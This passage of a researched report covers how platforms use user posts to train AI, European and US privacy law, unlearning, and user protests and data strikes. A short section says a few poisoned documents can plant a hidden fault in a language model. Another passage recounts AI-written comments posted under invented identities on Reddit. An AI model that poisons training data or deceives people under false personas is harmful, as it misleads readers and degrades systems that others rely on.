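The ruling has limited weight because the court issued it in fast-track proceedings after a preliminary review, and it doesn't bind other courts. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the reasoning convincing and in line with the regulators' assessments, while Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) notes that Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation, but only because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. FAU's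 *Blogged* (2025) reports that Paulina Jo Pesch, a legal scholar who studied both cases, raised serious concerns about them.

Noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on May 14, 2025, threatening a collective lawsuit and arguing that Meta should ask people for permission. The letter didn't stop Meta, which has trained on European posts since May 27, 2025. In a survey of about 1,000 German users that Noyb commissioned that summer, only 7% wanted Meta to train on their data. Noyb had an interest in the result, but the figure fits the evidence from Apple's tracking prompt that far fewer people agree when a company asks them.

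Many Europeans learned of the objection form only in October 2026, during the protest against Meta's commercial terms. Those terms concerned businesses' websites and didn't change how Meta uses personal posts. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, followed instructions that users were sharing. The form is several clicks deep in Instagram's privacy centre and asks people for their reasons. Some users received an email saying Meta had approved their objection. Cole, whose account is American, saw the option when she connected through London, but then got a message that the form was "only available to people in certain regions".

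Cole's article also makes the common mistake of saying that the GDPR requires explicit consent. If Meta needed consent, it would have to ask people first and could not rely on their failure to object.

### X and LinkedIn

The DPC went to Ireland's High Court in August 2024 to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, the first time the regulator had used this power. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The case ended without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. The DPC opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 that could decide that question, but it appears to be still open.

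X faced a second objection this autumn over Grok Bot, its AI agent. The bot had gathered information about people other than its users, and X had used some of it in training. X confirmed in November that it had suspended this use at the DPC's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, began training on members' data in 2024, but not in Europe. In September 2025 it announced that it would extend the training to the European Economic Area and Switzerland on November 3, using profile details and public posts but not private messages. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and turned the setting on by default. The Dutch data protection authority urged members to opt out before the deadline and warned that the data went back to 2003. LinkedIn started on schedule. It tells members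 that opting out stops future training but doesn't affect past training.

In all three cases, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), or a company's fear of it, did more to change the terms of the training than to prevent it. This follows from how the DPC works. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, through which it influences products before launch. Supervision can get users a better notice in weeks, whereas an inquiry may take years, but supervision produces few decisions that a user could cite in court.

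The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been firmer about private messages. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train on messages that their agents read in users' email and chat accounts. The companies, which the DPC didn't name, have promised not to. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it doesn't comply with the GDPR.

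### The proposed rule for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a GDPR article that would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The data protection authorities replied in February 2026 that the article wasn't necessary because their 2024 opinion already allowed companies to do this. According to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, they wanted any new article to mention the three-step test.

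The member states agreed on their own version on October 21, 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it keeps the balancing test and confirms the right to object to any AI processing. Sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally, and a company that found some would have to delete them or, if it couldn't, keep them out of the model's output. Another new article would let a buyer treat coded records as non-personal if it couldn't identify the people behind the codes, which would matter to the trade in companies' internal records.

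noyb's *AI* (2026) reads the same text as a general permission. In its view companies could use decades of old chats and posts for almost anything involving AI, and the promised safeguards only repeat duties that already exist. Schrems called it "digital expropriation". He is right that the article adds little protection, but if Cornelißen's reading is correct, a company could still lose on the balance. The article would mainly help companies in cases like Marta's, where they could cite the lawmakers' approval of AI training in general.

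The text isn't law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments and the Commission.

### What an objection reaches

Under the GDPR, a person can object to the use of their data on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop processing it unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. For AI training, the European Data Protection Board has suggested that companies offer an opt-out without conditions. Meta provides a form for objecting, and the approvals that Instagram users received suggest that it doesn't examine their reasons closely.

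A user's objection works best for future training. Meta must leave the user's posts out of any dataset it builds after the objection, though the user has no way to check. Norway's regulator told the press agency NTB that people can opt out but can hardly ever be certain of the result, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

A successful objection also lets Marta ask Meta to erase her post from training sets it has already built, but it doesn't cover copies that other companies scraped. Each company is responsible for its own copy, so she would have to identify them and object to each one. Regulators are trying to make that easier. Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* lists published lists of sources and opt-out registries among the measures that can help a scraper pass the balancing test.

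Marta also has little control over whether Meta trains on what other people post about her. If a friend uploads a photo of her at the finish line, whether Meta trains on it depends on the friend's account, and Meta warns that it may still use information about people who have objected when others post it. Marta has rights over the photo too, because it is data about her, but to act on them Meta would have to find every picture and caption in which she appears. Searching for her face would require the kind of processing she probably objects to. Paul is in a worse position, since he may not have a Facebook account or know that the post exists.

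### Removing a post from a trained model

If Meta trained a model on the post in June 2025, an objection in October 2026 comes too late to keep the post out of that model's training. The law is unsettled on whether the model contains personal data. According to the Board, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and a model isn't anonymous if someone could reasonably extract that data. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, which would mean that people can object to what a chatbot says about them but can't demand changes to the model itself. The Board's view fits the evidence better, because researchers have extracted names and contact details from finished models.

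Marta's post is unlikely to be extracted, though, because it probably appears only once in the training data. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models reproduced it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. A post that thousands of people copied would be at much greater risk, and its author would have a stronger claim.

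The only sure way to remove a post's influence is to retrain the model without it, which for a frontier model can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2019. A developer divides the data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a post, the developer retrains only the model whose data included it, using a twentieth of the full data. The method suits small classifiers, but language models need a lot of data, and twenty models each trained on a twentieth of it usually perform worse than one trained on all of it.

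Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these in 2024 and found that the models still showed about 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. The figure rose to 83% after the weights were rounded to lower precision, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding undid most of the change. According to privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), the Board concedes in its 2026 guidelines that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something.

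Developers can also filter a chatbot's output so that it doesn't repeat certain names or passages. A filter prevents much of the harm people fear, but the information stays in the model, and anyone who has the weights can run it without the filter. Meta has openly published weights for Llama, the family of models it trained on public posts, so neither Meta nor a regulator could recall the copies others have downloaded.

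### Orders to delete models

A regulator can avoid the problem of making a model unlearn particular data by ordering the company to delete the whole model, as the FTC has done several times. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz, to destroy the data and anything derived from them, including algorithms.

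The case closest to platform content involves Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, the company took millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and trained face recognition software that it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. In 2021 it agreed to delete the photos and any face recognition models it had developed with them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, pointed out that earlier settlements had let companies keep the technology they had built from improperly obtained data.

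The FTC made a similar demand in 2022 of WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' permission, and in 2023 of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. These orders deter companies more than fines can, because they take away the model a company built from the data. But they concerned fairly small, specialised systems, and the companies had broken a promise or a specific law, or had used the technology unfairly. An agency that ordered a company to delete a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would face much stronger resistance, and it would have to explain why one group's posts justified taking the chatbot away from everyone else.

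European regulators have the same power in principle. In the 2024 opinion, they wrote that they can order the erasure of unlawfully used data, or of the whole dataset or model if partial erasure isn't possible. So far, they have preferred to negotiate with the large platforms before training starts.

### A user in the United States

An American who wrote the same post as Marta has no general right to object. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, and the FTC can act only if a company has been unfair or deceptive. Meta told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that it had used adults' public posts dating back to 2007, except those users had made private. Americans can restrict or delete their old posts, which may keep the posts out of future training but also takes away their audience. Cole found no option to object in Instagram's settings when viewing them from the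 United States.

About twenty US states have privacy laws, but these do little to protect public posts. California lets people ask a company to delete their data and stop selling it, and since 2025 its law has recognised that an AI system can contain personal information. But the law excludes information that a person has made available to the general public, such as an unrestricted Facebook post. It also gives people no general right to stop a company from training its own models on data it holds.

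Illinois offers stronger protection for faces. Its 2008 biometric privacy law requires a company to get written permission before it scans someone's face, and lets people sue for $1,000 or more. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case brought under this law over its photo-tagging feature. Everalbum asked users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU before it turned on face recognition, but turned it on by default for everyone else.

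Facebook and Instagram users are suing Meta under Illinois's biometric privacy law for allegedly taking facial data from their photos to train AI. Meta has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports two of its arguments: that the law exempts Meta because it has a financial services subsidiary, and that the plaintiffs can't show it used their particular photos. Only Meta knows which photos it used, so the second argument could defeat almost any user's claim unless the court first orders the company to disclose its training data. In Europe, the GDPR puts the burden on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that its use of personal data is lawful.

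## What users have done in protest and what it changed

Under data protection law, people object individually to the use of their own data. Users have also protested in groups, hoping to change what a platform does with everyone's posts. Some rely on publicity, which can embarrass a company or worry its customers. Some delete old posts to withdraw training material, or stop writing new ones. A few spoil their posts to make models trained on them worse. Others organise and bargain for better terms.

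### Publicity

Publicity has worked best against companies whose customers pay and can easily leave. In August 2023, people noticed that the video-call company Zoom had given itself the right to train AI on its customers' content. Those customers included hospitals, schools and law firms, which could switch to Microsoft Teams or Google Meet. Within a week Zoom changed its terms to rule out training on calls and chats. In July 2025 WeTransfer, a file-sending service popular with designers, dropped a clause about machine learning within days of the first complaints.

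Social networks are hard to leave because a user would have to persuade friends to move too. Sarah Gilbert, a Reddit moderator who studies online communities at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* that unhappy users have "nowhere to go except just completely going offline". Users protested against platforms' terms long before chatbots. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 users' strike at Tuenti, a Spanish social network.

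### The Stack Overflow deletions of May 2024

Stack Overflow (2024) announced its partnership with OpenAI to contributors on May 6 and called such partnerships "another revenue stream". Readers voted the announcement down to a score of −1,065. More than 200 people supported a comment asking whether the people who wrote the answers would get credit, access to the model or a share of the profit. One contributor wrote that they felt "violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited". Another promised to deface their answers one by one.

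A Stack Overflow contributor named Ben tried to delete his highest-rated answers, but the site doesn't let people remove posts that others have accepted and voted for, so he replaced the text with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the answers and suspended his account for seven days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*. On Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, the volunteer moderator yagmoth555 wrote that staff had told moderators to suspend people for 30 days for a first offence, without warning, because restoring so many posts takes a long time.

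Stack Overflow argued that the posts belonged to a shared resource. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reproduces an email, which ITPro couldn't authenticate, telling a user that posts become part of the "collective efforts of others". Stack Overflow could also rely on the irrevocable licence in its terms. Some protesters cited the European right to erasure, but most programming answers contain little personal data beyond the author's name.

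The shared-resource argument is a good reason to keep the answers online. Other people had corrected them, commented on them and linked to them, and the programmers who rely on them had no part in the OpenAI deal. Several contributors pointed out that the site had been suspending people for mass deletions for years. But the shared-resource argument doesn't justify the deal. If an answer is the work of a community, it is hard to see why the company alone should decide whether to sell access to it.

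The protest didn't stop the deal. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. The comparison is misleading, because most of those users only read the site, while people like Ben had written some of its most popular answers. Still, a few hundred authors are a small part of the site's contributors. The company added a note about attribution to its announcement on May 14, and volunteers repaired much of the damage.

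### Why deleting late does little

Even if Stack Overflow had allowed the deletions, developers would have lost little. As yagmoth555 pointed out, the company had already published its data for download, and the Internet Archive had saved copies of most of the answers.

Suppose a site has 10 million answers, and an AI developer copied 95% of them before the protest began. Users then delete 10% of the answers. If the deleted answers are a random sample, the developer already has 950,000 of the 1 million and loses only 50,000, or 0.5% of the site, while the site's readers lose the full 10%. In general, the developer's loss is *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the share of content that users delete and *c* is the share already copied.

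The loss is smaller still as a share of all of a model's training data. In the daVinci-LLM project's data, Stack Exchange supplied about 20 billion of 7.5 trillion tokens. Losing 0.5% of the Stack Exchange tokens would remove 100 million, or one in every 75,000 tokens overall. Even a 10% deletion, if the developer had made no earlier copy, would remove less than 0.03% of the total.

Deleting answers works better against a developer that has promised to honour deletions, as Reddit says its licensees must, because the developer would have to remove all 1 million answers from its stored copies.

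### The Reddit blackout of June 2023

Reddit's moderators protested by closing their forums rather than deleting content. They objected to charges for using the company's data interface, due to begin on July 1, which threatened the phone apps and moderation tools that many of them used. The developer of Apollo, a popular iPhone app, estimated its charges at about $20 million a year.

On June 12, 2023, at least 7,000 Reddit forums went private, and much of the site failed to load for part of the day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit users come together in protest after highly unpopular API changes* (2023). Nearly 9,000 of more than 100,000 active forums took part that week, Fortune (2023) reported. They included some of the largest, with tens of millions of subscribers each.

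The organisers had planned to reopen after two days. On the first day Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told staff in a memo that the company had seen no significant effect on revenue and that "this one will pass as well". Morris (2023) reported that the memo leaked and strengthened the protesters' resolve. Moderators of more than 300 forums pledged to keep them closed indefinitely. Over 6,000 forums were still closed on June 14, and more than 4,000 two days later. Reddit then warned moderators that it could replace those who kept their forums closed, and most of the large forums reopened by the end of the month.

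Reddit kept the charges, and Apollo closed on June 30. The company had agreed to restore moderators' access to a data-archiving tool, but the organisers complained that this agreement came before the blackout, according to Techdirt's *Reddit Communities Decide To Extend Boycott After CEO Says It’s Almost Over*. The protest led to one lasting change, which favoured Reddit. Since autumn 2024, moderators have needed permission to make a forum private, and approval is automatic only for forums that are new or have fewer than 5,000 members, according to heise online's *Reaction to protests*. Laura Nestler, a Reddit vice president, said the company wouldn't reverse the rule.

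The blackout hid posts from readers and search engines, but every post stayed on Reddit's servers. It therefore put pressure on advertising but didn't threaten the supply of training data. The organisers had also announced a two-day limit, so the company knew how long it needed to wait. Reddit announced its licence with Google eight months after the blackout.

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators did better with a strike that began the same month. They objected to a new policy that stopped them removing most posts they suspected of being AI-generated. The company told Analytics Vidhya's *Breaking News* that the moderators' detection tools had an alarmingly high rate of false positives. The strikers chose representatives to negotiate, and in August the two sides agreed on rules that let moderators remove posts again on stronger evidence than a detector's score. The company also committed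 to keep publishing its data. The site needed people to clear spam every day, so the strike did more harm the longer it lasted.

### How large a data strike has to be

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) coined that term for the power people have over companies whose technology depends on their data. They list three ways to use it: withholding or deleting data (a data strike), contributing harmful data (data poisoning), and giving data to a competitor ("conscious data contribution").

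The best-known estimates of a strike's effect come from a study of a film recommender. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated users deleting all their ratings, retrained the system without those ratings, and checked how well it could still pick out films that people had rated highly. They compared the results with a list of films ranked by average rating, to measure how much of the benefit of personal recommendations the strike destroyed. The table gives the results for a strike by 30% of users.

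| Benefit of personal recommendations lost | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Across all users, including strikers | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Among users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Much of the damage falls on the strikers, who get generic recommendations because the system no longer knows their tastes. With 20 million ratings, the remaining users hardly notice a strike, since someone else has usually expressed a similar preference. A strike would need 77% of users to hurt them as much as a 30% strike does with the smaller dataset. Quartz calculated that 30% of Netflix's subscribers at the time was about 55 million people.

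The second row is the better guide to chatbots. A chatbot can answer a question about sorting dates without knowing what the person asking has posted. People who withhold their posts therefore don't make their own answers much worse, and their protest has to make the model worse for everyone to have an effect.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran the closest test on language models. They trained two small models, one on a large web collection and the other on the same collection without the sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which held 8% of the tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models averaged 42.5% and 42.8% respectively, practically no difference. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

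One reason is that other sites republish the same material. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with the *New York Times*. After filtering, 0.267% still did, about three-quarters of the original share.

The researchers did find losses in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text, and in questions about facts from tables and lists. Similarly, in the film study, when half the fans of horror films went on strike, accuracy fell about seven times as much for the other horror fans as for everyone else. A strike by a few specialists could therefore matter more than one by many people with common knowledge, if nobody has copied the specialists' work. The language models tested had 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, so the test can't rule out larger effects in the most advanced models.

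Users can put pressure on a platform with fewer people by giving their data to a rival than by deleting it. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a small company competing with a large one on four tasks, including predicting film ratings and spotting abusive comments. If 20% of users gave the small company their data, it got at least 80% of the way from a crude baseline to the best possible performance. When 30% of users took part, also deleting their data from the large company narrowed the gap between the two by at most another five percentage points, because the first contributions help a company with little data far more than the same deletions hurt one with plenty.

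Stack Overflow's contributors could lawfully copy their answers to a rival site, but that site would also need readers, money and moderators. After a dispute in 2015, some Reddit users moved to a competitor called Voat, which closed in 2020.

### Spoiling the data

Ben's protest message was a crude attempt to spoil data, and moderators removed it within an hour. Another contributor proposed posting only answers written by OpenAI's models, so that the models would be trained on their own output.

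Researchers reported in 2025 that a small number of spoiled documents can create a hidden fault in a language model, even when its training data are very large. This gives protesters less power than it might seem, because a hidden fault can win a concession only if the company knows about it and believes the protesters can stop causing it. If the company finds the spoiled posts, it can delete them, and the protest then has the same effect as a data strike.

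Spoiling can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A wrong answer posted to mislead a model can mislead a programmer first, and bad medical advice from a model harms patients rather than the model's developer. Spoiling may break the law as well as the site's rules. Vincent, Li and colleagues rate poisoning as the hardest of their three methods to justify.

A milder method is to steer a model without making it worse. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a theory in which some of a platform's users agree to change their data in the same way, so that the model learns a link they want. For example, warehouse workers on a job-search website might all add the same phrase to their profiles, hoping that the site's software will associate it with reliable staff. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) suggests that larger platforms may be easier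 to influence this way.

Groups can also undermine each other. In experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group reached its goal almost every time when it acted alone, but its success rate could fall to nearly 25% when a second group also acted. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real protests are usually split between groups. This work mostly concerns software that sorts or recommends things, and it is uncertain how far it applies to chatbots.

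### Bargaining as a group

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their agreement prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). The writers' strike shut down much of the industry but didn't settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes.

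In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers and ordinary users should bargain collectively, through trusted organisations that negotiate the terms on which AI developers use their information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so sellers who compete with each other drive its price towards zero. If a thousand photographers each sell separately, a developer can turn down anyone who asks for more than a token fee, but a group that controls all their pictures can refuse to sell.

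Competition law can be an obstacle to collective bargaining, because independent sellers who agree on a price may be forming an illegal cartel. In the United States, employees' unions have an exemption that freelancers and people who post online generally lack. Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask governments to clarify the rules and create safe harbours for such groups.

An organisation representing Reddit's users could withhold only their future posts, because Reddit can already license the old ones to others. It would also have to stop developers from scraping the new posts, or the developers would have no reason to negotiate.

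### Why some protests worked

The table compares the outcomes of the main protests, including some from earlier sections. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority banned Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day it disobeyed. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and let them opt out.

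| Protest | What the protesters had | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow deletions, 2024 | A few hundred scattered users | Restored posts and suspended accounts |
| Reddit blackout, 2023 | Moderators of nearly 9,000 forums | No change to the charges, and later a rule against sudden closures |
| Stack Overflow moderators, 2023 | Volunteers whose work the site needed daily | Negotiated rules on AI-generated posts |
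| Zoom's terms, 2023 | Paying customers with other services to choose from | A promise not to train on calls |
| Meta's training in Brazil, 2024 | A regulator that could impose fines | A two-month ban, then notice and a right to refuse |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | A union and an expired contract | Limits on AI, but no rule on training |
| Spirit flight attendants, 2026 | A union and a court hearing | Excluded records and an independent assessor |
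| Meta's commercial terms, 2026 | Trade associations, courts and regulators | A suspension with no new date |

Most of the successful groups had identifiable members and someone who could speak for them. Spirit could settle with the flight attendants' union, but nobody could have promised Stack Overflow that users would stop deleting their posts. Zoom's customers succeeded without an organisation, because each could cancel a subscription and the company could see how much money it stood to lose.

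A deadline helps protesters only if someone can enforce it. Reddit's moderators faced a July 1 deadline but had no court or regulator to ask for a delay. Norway's publishers also faced a deadline, but a judge in Oslo suspended Meta's terms two days before they were due to take effect. The flight attendants' objection mattered because Spirit needed a judge's approval to complete the sale.

These are only eight cases, and the best-known protests may not be typical. The outcomes also depend on how much each group asked for, because a company is much more likely to accept limits on a deal than to give up the income from it. Zoom could give up training on calls and still sell video meetings, and Spirit's creditors still received Google's $10 million. But Reddit's moderators wanted the company to cut a price it considered essential to becoming profitable, and Stack Overflow's contributors wanted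 it to abandon a source of revenue while its original business was shrinking.

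## How platform data affects models, and how models affect the platforms

Stack Overflow's contributors couldn't withhold their answers in 2024, but programmers have since almost stopped writing new ones. Most now ask a chatbot trained partly on the old answers. When a site like this stops getting new posts, the loss to AI developers depends on what its earlier posts contributed to their models.

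### What platforms record besides text

A platform holds the text that a developer could copy from its web pages, along with records of what people did with that text, and a model can learn from both.

On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted, usually after trying it, and other readers vote on the answers. The accepted answer isn't always the one with the most votes. For example, an accepted answer from 2013 may have 40 votes and a later one 900, because the language changed and the old code no longer runs. The edit history shows the code before and after each correction, often with a note on the reason.

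GitHub has more records of this kind. Programmers save their work as commits, each containing a change to the code and a short message describing it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected four terabytes of commits and trained models to treat the message as an instruction and the change as the response. Code reviews link criticism of particular lines to the author's next version of those lines.

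Test results may be the most useful records because, unlike a forum post about repairing a boiler, they let a computer check the model's work. A test is a small program that checks whether other code does what it should. When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that failed before the fix and passes after it. An AI developer can take the code from before the fix, give the model the bug report, and run the test on whatever the model writes. The model gets a reward if the test passes, and nobody has to grade the answer.

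### How much models gain

The best measurements of how platform data affects models concern public code. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues pre-trained fairly small models with and without code. Code improved scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on general knowledge, and made the models far better at programming. The comparison is fair, but a frontier model might gain more or less.

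Tests from GitHub projects also help in post-training. In 2024, Jiayi Pan and colleagues assembled 2,438 tasks, each with tests, from public Python projects and trained models to work on them as agents. The share of real bug reports that the models could resolve rose by up to 19 percentage points. This is strong evidence because success was measured by running tests, though the models started out poor at such work.

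The evidence for interaction data is weaker. GitHub says users accepted more Copilot suggestions after it trained on Microsoft employees' sessions, but it gave no figures. Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. The rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, so it rises if the model improves, but also if the tool stops showing low-confidence suggestions.

In 2025 Cursor's engineers reported that a new version of the Tab feature made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers typed as much as before, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, but had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is a real improvement, but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 28% figure. GitHub could test its own claim by randomly assigning users the old or new model in the same week, then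 counting how much of the accepted code was still there a month later.

### Training on popular posts from X

Votes on Stack Overflow tend to favour answers that work, while likes and reposts on X reward other qualities. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from the most popular posts (*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*). They drew two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million public posts. The "junk" set held posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control set held posts of more than 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. They continued the pre-training of four finished open models on these posts, then gave every model the same brief training in following instructions.

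The table shows how Llama 3 8B, one of the four, scored out of 100 on answering school science questions step by step and on finding the most common words in a long text.

| Posts used in the extra training | Science questions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| Control posts only | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 83.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 62.7 |
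| Junk only | 57.2 | 52.3 |

Most of the new mistakes on the science questions happened because the model skipped its reasoning and went straight to an answer. Popularity mattered separately from length. The junk model trained on posts selected by popularity alone scored 16.6 points below its control on the science questions, compared with 10 points for the one trained on posts selected by length alone. Later training on instruction examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, repaired only part of the damage and left the model about 17 points below the original on the science questions.

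The experiment is good evidence that such posts can do harm, because the models in each comparison differed only in the posts they were trained on. It is weaker evidence about commercial models. No developer would finish training a model only on posts from X, and a mixture with 20% junk did hardly any more harm than the control posts, which lowered the model's score by five points.

Xing and colleagues also had a language model sort the posts by content, with sensational or superficial posts classed as junk. This junk did less damage, and on the science questions the harm disappeared once a fifth of the posts were good. The paper's most quoted finding, that junk gives models "dark" personality traits, is the least reliable. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 in the original model to 75.7 after training on junk alone, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts and to 29.4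 after an even mixture.

SpaceX's AI unit has all of X's posts. If it used likes to pick out the best ones, as other developers have used votes on Reddit, it might pick some of the worst.

### Posts that no person wrote

Some posts on these platforms come from software. In 2017 Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Chatbots have since made bots more convincing. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency. They identified the accounts from ChatGPT refusals posted by accident. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* includes a December 2023 example of similar bots with verified accounts on X. Searching for refusals finds only the bots that post them, so it can't show how many bots there are.

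Zhen Sun and colleagues ran 2.4 million posts from 2022 to 2024 through software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. The share of posts that it attributed to AI rose from about 2% to 39% on the question site Quora and from about 2% to 37% on the blogging site Medium, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The starting figures are from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so they are probably mostly false alarms.

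Reddit's low figure may partly reflect posts that the software missed. In 2025 moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over four months, under invented identities. Members had argued with the comments without knowing that AI wrote them.

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of the chatbot's release. Samia Kabir and colleagues checked its answers to 517 of the site's questions and found errors in 52% of them. Programmers who were shown answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but errors like these still make votes less useful for training, because voters find it harder to tell that an answer is wrong when it is fluent.

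### The fall in Stack Overflow's questions

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reported the figures in this table, which come from a public query of Stack Overflow's database.

| Month | New questions | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 | 52.7% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2.0% |
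| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |

Nearly half of the fall, 98,049 questions out of 206,200, came before ChatGPT. Between the peak and ChatGPT's release, the monthly number of questions fell at a rate that would halve it about every nine years, but since then it has halved about every seven months. If the site had kept losing the same number of questions each month as it did before ChatGPT, it would have received about 66,000 in September 2026.

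The count leaves out questions that users or moderators have deleted. Older months have had more time for deletions, so the true fall is probably a little steeper. Recent totals also change with the date of the query, and counts for July 2026 have ranged from 1,442 down to 1,175. The count also excludes answers, comments, edits and visits by people who only read.

The earlier decline has several likely causes. Newcomers complained that regulars closed their questions as duplicates and treated them rudely. Some learners preferred video, and from about 2020 many programmers joined chat groups on Discord and Telegram where asking was easier, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*. Part of the decline may also reflect success, since a site meant to have each question asked only once should get fewer new ones as its archive fills up.

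### Separating AI from the other causes

Simply comparing Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT can't separate these causes. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187, but some of that decline would have happened anyway. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, researchers need to estimate what Stack Overflow would have looked like without it.

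*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect on posting by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in either country. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at. With this method, called difference-in-differences, if posts fell to 70% of their earlier level on Stack Overflow and to 94% on the comparison sites, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a fall of about 26%, because 70 is about 26% below 94.

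Stack Overflow's weekly posts dropped by about a third in six months, from 60,000 to 40,000. The researchers attributed an average fall of 15% over that period to ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT despite restricted access, so the estimate is, if anything, too low. The estimated fall in questions alone was smaller, at about 10%, and statistically weaker.

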